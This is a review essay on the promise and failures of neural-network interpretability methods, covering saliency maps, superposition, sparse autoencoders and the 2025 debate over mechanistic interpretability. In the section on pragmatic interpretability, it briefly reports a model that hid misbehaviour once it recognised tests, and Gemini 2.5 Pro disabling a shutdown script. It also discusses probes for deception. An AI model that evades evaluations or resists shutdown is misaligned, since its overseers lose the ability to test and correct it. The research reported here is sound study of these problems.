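# Promise and disappointment in neural network interpretability, 2013 to 2026

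## What interpretability methods claim to show

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does. Engineers want such explanations to predict and control a model's behaviour, and scientists hope to learn from models that outperform their own tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early period in which much of the work used models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. When much larger networks took over, researchers began to ask why a model had made a particular decision, and later how it solves a whole class of problems. Work on that last question is usually called mechanistic interpretability.

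Since 2013, researchers have developed a series of methods that at first seemed to fully answer these questions. Later tests showed that many of these methods supported only narrower claims. Knowing what happens inside a network makes those tests easier to follow.

### From input to output

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel and the output list holds one score per category, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Between the two lists lie layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron does a small sum: it multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through a simple rule. One common rule, the ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero:

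a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the neuron's activation. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −2.5, so the activation is zero. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these numbers at one layer, which they treat as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Language models follow the same pattern with more components. They take in text as word-pieces, or tokens, and each neuron has one activation per token.

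The weights start out random. Training feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides what any neuron should respond to. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

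Anyone who has the weights can reproduce every output exactly, but the weights explain little. The −1 in the example sets how much one number counts in another neuron's sum, but it does not show what in the world makes either number large. A weight's effect also depends on the other weights and the inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3, the total is so far below zero that a small change to either input does not change the output. A large model has billions of such weights. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses "black box" in this sense, for a system whose weights and computations are visible but whose encoded knowledge is not.

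Researchers had every weight of a very small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, but they understood its method only in retrospect. A person would add the numbers and carry, while the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Testing its outputs would not have revealed this method either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical outputs but compute them in radically different ways, one by a rule that generalises and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

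### Neurons, directions and features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear, or the fact that a sentence is in French. The simplest hope is that each neuron represents one feature, and sometimes the evidence for this is good. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons by the count of Distill, the journal that published the essay. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation began to activate strongly. They also built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these closely mimicked the originals.

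A feature need not be a single neuron. In a layer with two neurons, every input can be plotted as a point on a plane, and each neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. A researcher can also measure the point's position along a diagonal, which combines the two activations. Any such line is a direction, and a single neuron corresponds to a direction along an axis. Part of the evidence that features are directions comes from the vectors that language software assigns to words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the best-known result, that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

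InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that undercuts the simplest hope, that each neuron detects one thing. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a shape that cats and cars share, they generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. The researchers call neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons make a network much harder to interpret. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

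Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated things. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Their evidence came from InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that cleanly detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the overlap frees neurons for other features.

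*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, exact example of the trade-off, restated here with cats and cars. A layer that can hold only one number stores a cat as +1, a car as −1, and their sum if both are present. The readout interprets a positive value as a cat, a negative value as a car, and zero as neither. This fails only when a picture contains both, because +1 and −1 cancel. If each appears independently in one picture out of a hundred, that happens in about one picture out of ten thousand. The scheme works only if the readout treats positive and negative values differently. A readout that can only multiply the stored number by a constant and add another constant recovers at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare cats and cars become.

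Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose two separate neurons represent "cat" and "car". If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, but its responses alone do not show that superposition is the cause.

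### The questions the methods answer

Interpretability methods differ most usefully in the question that each one answers.

- Which parts of the input mattered? A saliency map marks each pixel by how sharply the output would change if that pixel changed slightly, while post-hoc explainers such as LIME and SHAP score words or image regions after training, often from the model's outputs alone.
- Which training examples mattered? An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training example had more or less weight.
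- What information is present inside? A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from another model's activations.
- What does a unit stand for? Researchers write a label in words for a neuron, or they first re-express the activations through a dictionary, a large learned set of directions of which only a few are active at a time, and then label its entries.
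- What does a component cause? Researchers remove or overwrite part of the network (ablation), or copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching), and record how the output changes.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Input attribution, which includes saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, identifies the inputs that matter but not how the network processes them. Influence functions trace a behaviour to the training data but do not explain the internal computation. A probe can show that a property is readable from a layer even if the layer does not use it.

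Shi and colleagues make these gaps explicit with a six-level scale for claims about a feature. The first level requires that some decoder can recover something about the property from the activations, and the second that it can do so to a stated accuracy. The third requires that the researcher has found the actual direction the feature occupies. The fourth requires that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour, and the fifth that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher described. The sixth requires that the account predicts the results of experiments that were not used to construct it.

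### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to tell wolves from dogs, and nearly every wolf photograph in the training set shows snow. The network comes to rely on snow, because detecting it is enough to get most answers right. The engineer then runs an explanation method on a wolf picture, and the method highlights the animal's muzzle and ears. An explanation is plausible if it satisfies a human reader, and faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. This one is plausible, since a person would also look at the muzzle and ears, but it is not faithful, because the model relies on the snow. A method that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but the engineer might well conclude that it was broken.

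Suppose an interpretability method highlights a wolf's muzzle to explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", when the network was relying on the snow in the background. An engineer can discover this by editing the photograph, but not by looking at the highlighted muzzle. If the wolf score collapses when the engineer replaces the snow with grass, or the network answers "wolf" when a dog is pasted onto snow, the highlighted face was a poor account of the decision. This example is invented, but Sharkey and colleagues cite real image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

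An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, as when it marks the face and the classifier does rely on the face. But people often judge explanations by eye, and their approval cannot distinguish this case from the snowy one. An interpretability illusion is a result that looks like a valid explanation but does not reflect the model's computation. The highlighted muzzle in the snowy case is one example. A neuron label can be another. If the dozen images that excite a neuron most strongly all show cats, "cat detector" will seem an excellent label, even if the neuron responds almost as strongly to cars.

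### Controls and baselines

Since an illusion looks right, exposing it takes a test that could come out against the method. Two such tests recur in every episode.

A control runs the same method where there is nothing to find. If the method still produces a finding, its earlier findings are much weaker evidence. Davies and Khakzar explain that, with enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise almost any task, whatever the underlying model has learned. If a probe names parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy, but the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels for every word in the vocabulary nearly as well, the accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Other controls replace the trained network with a random one, or hold part of the method close to its random starting point. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their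 random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

A baseline is a simpler method that a new one must beat on the same task. For the cat-and-car code from earlier, the baseline can be a code that stores only the cat and always reports "no car". Let p be the share of pictures that contain a cat, which is also the share that contain a car, and count each wrong report as one unit of error. The shared code gets both features wrong whenever both are present, so its average error is 2p². The baseline is wrong whenever there is a car, so its average error is p. The shared code therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and when p is one in a hundred, its error is one fiftieth of the baseline's.

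But that baseline is weak because it guesses zero for the missing feature. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the feature's average value instead lowers the baseline's average squared error to p(1 − p), so the shared code wins only when p is below one third. At p = 0.4, the shared code's error is 0.32, compared with 0.40 for the weak baseline and 0.24 for the better one. Whether the method succeeds on this task therefore depends on how much effort went into the baseline, which is why arguments over interpretability results so often become arguments over whether the baseline was fair.

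A probe can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, it may predict real labels far better than arbitrary ones, and so pass its control, but do no better than a plain count of the words in the input.

In the history that follows, an episode is a case where researchers publicly presented a method as showing what a model does, and the method then failed a published test. Objections in principle without a test do not count, nor do techniques that their makers offered only as a source of hypotheses. A method that fails such a test can still be useful. Barez and colleagues, for example, consider input attribution insufficient on its own for explaining internal computation, but still find it helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing.

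## Three readings of the record

Researchers who accept the same refutations disagree about what to expect from future work, and in 2025 their views settled into three positions. Some critics expect further attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to fail as earlier ones did. Defenders see a young science whose researchers catch their own errors and replace weak methods with stronger ones. A Google DeepMind team that had pursued full reverse-engineering now wants to keep the tools and drop that goal.

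### The record predicts failure

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott put the pessimistic case in May 2025, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their target is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits, a circuit being a subset of a network's components that carries out one behaviour. They list results that caused excitement and then lost much of their force:

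- Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015 and generates images that excite a chosen neuron. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, and images that nobody has hand-picked often look too abstract to match to a human concept.
- Saliency maps, some of which barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT. The sentences that excited it most shared a clear pattern, which vanished when researchers switched to another dataset.
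- A circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders, the networks that learn a dictionary of features. They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on this work "roughly nonexistent", but the failures on the list vary in severity. The Chinchilla researchers found components that mattered, whereas some of the saliency maps looked much the same whether or not the network had been trained. The list also leaves out influence functions, which researchers discredited and later revived.

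Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a reason to expect a sixth method to disappoint, since five earlier disappointments do not show that it will. They define a complex system as one with a huge number of weakly connected components and with properties that a few of those components would lack. Scientists who study such systems rarely start from the smallest parts. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributes. They argue that large neural networks are also complex systems, and that their complexity is part of what makes them capable, so an explanation built up from single neurons starts at the wrong level.

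Their other argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could explain the model, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation can leave out rare cases, but risks often arise in those cases.

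Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had made a similar argument in 2019 against explaining opaque models after training. She argued that an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore misdescribe the model somewhere. She concluded that engineers should build models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice.

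The size argument is stronger against a complete explanation of a model than against an explanation of one behaviour, because a model with terabytes of weights may use only a small part of them to finish a given sentence. Whether researchers can isolate that part is an empirical question. The Chinchilla result is a bad sign, since the part the researchers isolated accounted for only some of the behaviour.

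Refuted findings may even set a field back. Some researchers build on a striking result, and others then spend months showing that the effect was noise or held only in chosen examples. Both groups could have spent that time adding to lasting knowledge. But some of the researchers who refuted these findings also produced controls that later methods have to pass, so their work is wasted only if later researchers ignore those controls.

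Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut the resources for mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will not succeed, but they would still look inside models. They favour representation engineering instead, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplify or suppress what they find. They credit it with making models more honest and more robust to attack. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, and the two list its successes without the controls and baselines they use to criticise the older techniques.

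### The record shows a science correcting itself

Lee Sharkey's June 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, treats similar failures as a normal part of research. Sharkey, also the lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, researchers share a set of concepts and methods until they accumulate results that these cannot explain, which leads to a crisis and then to new concepts.

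Sharkey finds two such cycles in interpretability, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some machine-learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding some counted as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons caused problems for that wave. From 2022 researchers turned to sparse dictionaries, which produced new anomalies. Small dictionaries miss features, the entries of large ones break down into further parts, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey dates the resulting crisis to 2025.

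His tentative candidate for a way out is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. If W is the full list of weights, the method looks for components P that add up to it:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Infinitely many sets of components satisfy this equation, so the method also requires that each input need as few components as possible and that each component be as simple as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to delete it without changing the output on any input that does not use this fact. Sharkey argues that because the components must add up to W, the decomposition cannot omit mechanisms the way a dictionary that is too small omits features.

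The researcher Adam Shai replied that this looks much like the existing approach with weights in place of activations. Another commenter pointed out that a researcher might explain many small components and be left with a large one that nobody can explain, in which case the missing part would only have changed form. Sharkey describes these as early ideas and says the methods are not yet scalable or robust enough to show that they resolve the anomalies in practice.

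Kuhn's scheme can also fit almost any run of failures, since each one can count as an anomaly on the way to something better. A commenter on Sharkey's post made this complaint more sharply, arguing that researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set their work apart from older explanation methods with known weaknesses, and that their own methods then failed in the same ways. Sharkey concedes that the field inherited most of its concepts from computational neuroscience, which has made slow progress. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' standard tools to a microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. The tools produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip processes information.

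The self-correction reading therefore needs evidence that newer methods do better than older ones on a common measure. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, offers some in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao's measures all replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts and test whether the model still works. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether performance drops. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps out everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, performance should not drop.

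Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest of these measures. Researchers therefore have to use weaker versions, and they make progress by passing steadily stronger ones. Gao regards this as healthy because the field still has plenty of room to improve on its measures. Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite the same zero as evidence for their view. The two interpretations differ on whether techniques are actually progressing towards passing the stronger tests.

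Gao's evidence that they do is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022 researchers studied how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. They did not try to explain the model's other main type of layer. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

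Gao's team also passed a stricter test, in which they replaced every component outside the circuit with its average value over the whole training text. Earlier work used the average over sentences from the task, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the presence of two names, and so gives the model part of the answer.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison has a weakness, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret. This approach is closer to Rudin's advice than to reverse-engineering. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models, but reports that neurons picked at random from the new models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

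Gao argues for attempting this harder task even though less demanding methods bring results sooner, and compares those methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout narrows things down slightly and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger reveals many false assumptions at once. Understanding matters most when behaviour alone cannot distinguish two hypotheses, such as that a model is sincerely helpful or that it is only pretending to be. It should also carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a chance of noticing when the reason no longer holds.

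One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Looking up the relevant detail for each question would not be enough either, the commenter said, because a perfect answer would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. A defender could settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, but the commenter argued that this would leave little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. Gao allows that full understanding might not be possible, and defends the attempt as a bet with a large payoff.

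Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most optimistic reading in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that the field had a realistic path to an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

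Amodei also gave figures that weaken his case for optimism. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3 per cent. He was also partly making the case for his own company's investment, since Anthropic meant to seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. There was optimism outside the companies too. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that success stories were multiplying fast even as outsiders' responses ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

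### Keep the tools, drop the ambition

In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He had once thought interpretability had a small chance of being enormously important, but had come to think it had a high chance of being moderately important. In December his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out a way of working based on that judgement.

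Nanda's team gives several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering looks out of reach. One is superposition, which can extend across several layers. Models now use long chains of reasoning and many calls to outside tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated. Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one component, others can compensate, so the experiment understates what the component did. Models designed to be interpretable, which Rudin recommends, have shown some progress but no sign of becoming efficient enough for the largest systems. The team does not rule out that ambitious work will succeed with time, and presents it as one bet among several.

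Nanda's team asks researchers to work towards proxy tasks instead of complete understanding. A proxy task is a test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones, and that a method can clearly pass or fail. Success on a good proxy task should make the researcher believe that the real problem is closer to being solved. The team spent much of 2024 improving the accuracy and sparsity of sparse autoencoders, though nobody could say how much an error of a given size mattered. It later concluded that it had learned far more from trying the autoencoders on actual tasks.

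Researchers should also try the simplest methods first. These include rewording the prompt, training a probe, reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and steering (adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one). They should build something more elaborate only when these fail.

Nanda's team takes its leading example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of investment. The model's real rate of misbehaviour may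 not be 8 per cent, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, which Nanda's team calls a central difficulty with such experiments. The method resembles the representation engineering that Hendrycks favours, so the critics and the pragmatists largely agree about which tools have worked.

Another example did not require access to activations. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they wrote in the prompt that the shutdown did, it always complied. Nanda's team no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. It now thinks rigour comes from trying to falsify a hypothesis with several kinds of evidence.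 An earlier post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, had similarly argued that interpretability belongs in a portfolio of safeguards because its problems are no easier to solve than those of testing behaviour.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues against this approach. It distinguishes two standards of success: whether researchers learned something true about how a model represents or computes things, and whether a chosen measure improved. Work on a model's internals is slow and laborious, but under the pragmatic approach it competes with easier methods that ignore the internals. Projects that don't beat those methods are dropped, even if they produced real understanding, and over time understanding stops counting. The post advises researchers to commit to one standard or the other.

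Nanda's team had partly anticipated this. Their proxy tasks can test understanding directly, as when some researchers give a model a secret goal and others try to discover it, or when a hypothesis predicts that a particular change to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. They also explicitly relax the demand for baselines when a project explains a phenomenon rather than contributing a new method. Such a project mainly has to make non-trivial predictions that come true, while a new method must beat the existing ones. The criticism does hold for the ambitious programme, because the team wants to judge that too by how much it helps with tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* names no line of research that yielded understanding and was then abandoned for losing to a baseline, so for now the effect is a plausible but undocumented risk.

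Gerard Boxo raises a different objection. An engineer can train a probe to detect deception without understanding the model, but Boxo argues that somebody must then do the work of understanding to establish that the probe is trustworthy. Nanda's team has a related worry that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now", and so miss strategic deception.

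### Five points of dispute

Much of this disagreement is about matters that evidence can settle. It comes down to five questions.

1. Does a correction end a method or narrow its use? Hendrycks and Hiscott count a refuted method as a failure. Nanda's team counts sparse autoencoders as a tool with a smaller job, weak when researchers already know what they are looking for but useful for turning up things that nobody expected, such as an internal signal for whether the model recognises a name. For the narrower claim to hold, the method has to pass a fair test on the smaller job.

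2. Do causal experiments escape the errors of correlational ones? A researcher who records which sentences excite a neuron learns only what occurs together. Ablation and activation patching should reveal causes, and Gao's measures depend on this. But causal results can mislead too. Nanda described to Wiblin an experiment that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had rewritten a stored fact. Later work found that a prompt that mentioned the tower and then asked for Barack Obama's birthplace could also produce "Rome". The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to drown out the old one, which was still there.

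3. Does the unexplained remainder shrink? Amodei's 3 per cent leaves room for steady growth, and Sharkey hopes that splitting up the weights will leave nothing out. Nanda's team sees an error that persists. If larger dictionaries keep reducing the remainder, time favours the ambitious programme. If the error levels off, Hendrycks and Hiscott have better grounds for thinking that part of what networks do has no short description.

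4. Does understanding beat simple baselines? Hendrycks and Hiscott think it does not, and Nanda's team has often found that a well-chosen dataset or prompt works better. Gao expects the advantage to appear where behaviour alone cannot decide between hypotheses. Exercises with a planted flaw can test this if some teams have access to the model's internals and others do not. The objection from *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* still applies to the result, since losing to a baseline on one task does not show that researchers learned nothing.

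5. Do new methods face the old tests sooner? In a science that corrects itself, the gap between a claim and its first serious test should shorten, and researchers should run the known controls before they publish. If the critics are right, the same errors will keep returning under new names. A recent case gives something to each side. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. As *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out, such a description can include thoughts that the activations do not contain, which is the familiar failure of a plausible explanation that is not faithful. But the warning came from the limitations section of Anthropic's own paper.

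## Whether saliency maps reflect the trained model

In 2013, image classifiers were setting accuracy records that their makers could not explain. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argued that without understanding why existing models worked, the search for better ones was trial and error. Saliency maps offered a quick explanation of a single decision. Researchers later tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

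### How a gradient becomes a picture

If a model only multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the products, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like such a sum. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of this local approximation as the map. These weights are the gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the score S for a category changes as each input number changes. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the map takes the steepest slope of the three:

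M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

Here I is the image, i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is the colour channel.

An input's slope can differ from its contribution to the output. The neuron from earlier has weights of 0.5 and −1. For inputs of 3 and 1, the slopes are 0.5 and −1, so a gradient map shows the second input as twice as important, even though the first adds 1.5 to the total and the second subtracts 1. For inputs of 1 and 3, the neuron is off, both slopes are zero and the map is blank, although the second input switched the neuron off. One variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the input value, which gives 1.5 and −1 in the first case.

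Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, which produces a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of activations. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two maps to recover fine detail.

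Each map took only a single backward pass to compute and needed no labels beyond those used in training. The maps also tended to fall on the right object. Simonyan's team used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where its entry had a top-five error of 46.4 per cent. The team's fully supervised entry from the year before had an error of 50.0 per cent, while the 2013 winner had 29.9 per cent. This was good evidence that the maps carried information about where objects were. But a colour-segmentation step had extended each map to the rest of the object, and a method can find an object without showing that the network relied on it.

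### Small changes to the input

An engineer can store the same handwritten digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this choice to test saliency methods in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a digit classifier on the first encoding, then built a second network for the other encoding by changing only the constants in the first layer. If every input shifts by m, replacing each constant b with b − wᵀm cancels the shift exactly. Both networks then have the same weights, activations, outputs and gradients.

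Gradient × input gave different maps for the two networks, and the two-input neuron shows why. If both inputs fall by 1, from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, adding a constant of −0.5 restores the activation of 0.5. But the products of slope and input change from 1.5 and −1 to 1 and 0, so the second input now appears not to matter. Multiplying by the input treats zero as the absence of a signal, and which pixels are zero depends on the encoding. Integrated Gradients, which measures importance against a chosen reference image, gave the same map after the uniform shift when the reference was black, but not when it was all zeros. Shifting the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead made the checkerboard appear in the map.

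The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did not change, because they depend on the weights, which were identical. Kindermans and colleagues therefore found a fault in only some saliency methods. They suggested normalising the data as a remedy, but warned that this would not protect against every transformation.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the image. They searched for the change that would disturb the map most without moving any pixel value by more than a small amount ε or changing the predicted category. On 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, these attacks changed the maps drastically but barely affected the network's confidence. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. Random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 8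 also changed the maps considerably, and on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

The map changes because the network's score is curved. If H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ. A linear model has no curvature, so its map never changes. A deep network's score changes slope constantly, and an attacker can add up tiny effects across a very large number of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also showed that the image changes that most disturb the map can lie at right angles to those that most disturb the prediction, so the label can stay the same.

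They attributed the instability to the network, not to errors in the maps. A gradient map gives the slope at one exact input, and after the attack it correctly gives the slope at a slightly different input. Work on more robust networks supports this. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks have maps that follow the structures in the image more closely, and *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) found that such training also makes the maps much harder to disturb. The training did not bring the maps closer to human attention, however. At every strength of training, the top 5 per cent of the map's pixels overlapped by only 32 to 34 per cent with a record of where people had looked.

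Accuracy for one exact set of pixel values is little reassurance to a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. But a fragile map can still be faithful in the sense defined earlier. To show that a map is unfaithful, researchers needed a control in which the network had learned nothing.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two controls in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent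 of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map looks the same with and without the randomisation, it does not depend on what the network has learned and so cannot help anyone debug it.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the model test because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomized, across all the architectures and datasets tested. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, the Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained weights and from completely random ones were virtually indistinguishable.

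Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. As the researchers randomised an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible in both maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the category, became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

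Random networks can produce such convincing pictures because of how convolution works. Suppose a network slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The filter covers a pixel at nine positions, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights that cover it at the positions where the ReLU is on. Inside a flat area such as a clear sky, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the border of an object, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows the object's outline even if the filter weights are random.

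An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model or training, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, since the outline of a bird next to the prediction "bird" looks like a reason for it. Their proof that the maps pick out edges covers only a one-layer network, and they suggested that something similar might happen in deeper ones. The maps from fully random networks, however, are direct evidence that the pictures do not require learning.

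### The dispute over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had produced part of this result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network's map will probably highlight it, and a trained network's map should too. Similar maps may therefore not be evidence against the method. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

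They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map must differ from a random network's. In one task, they put together ImageNet pictures from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both objects. In another, they added a shape to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the item it was trained to name. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on these tasks.

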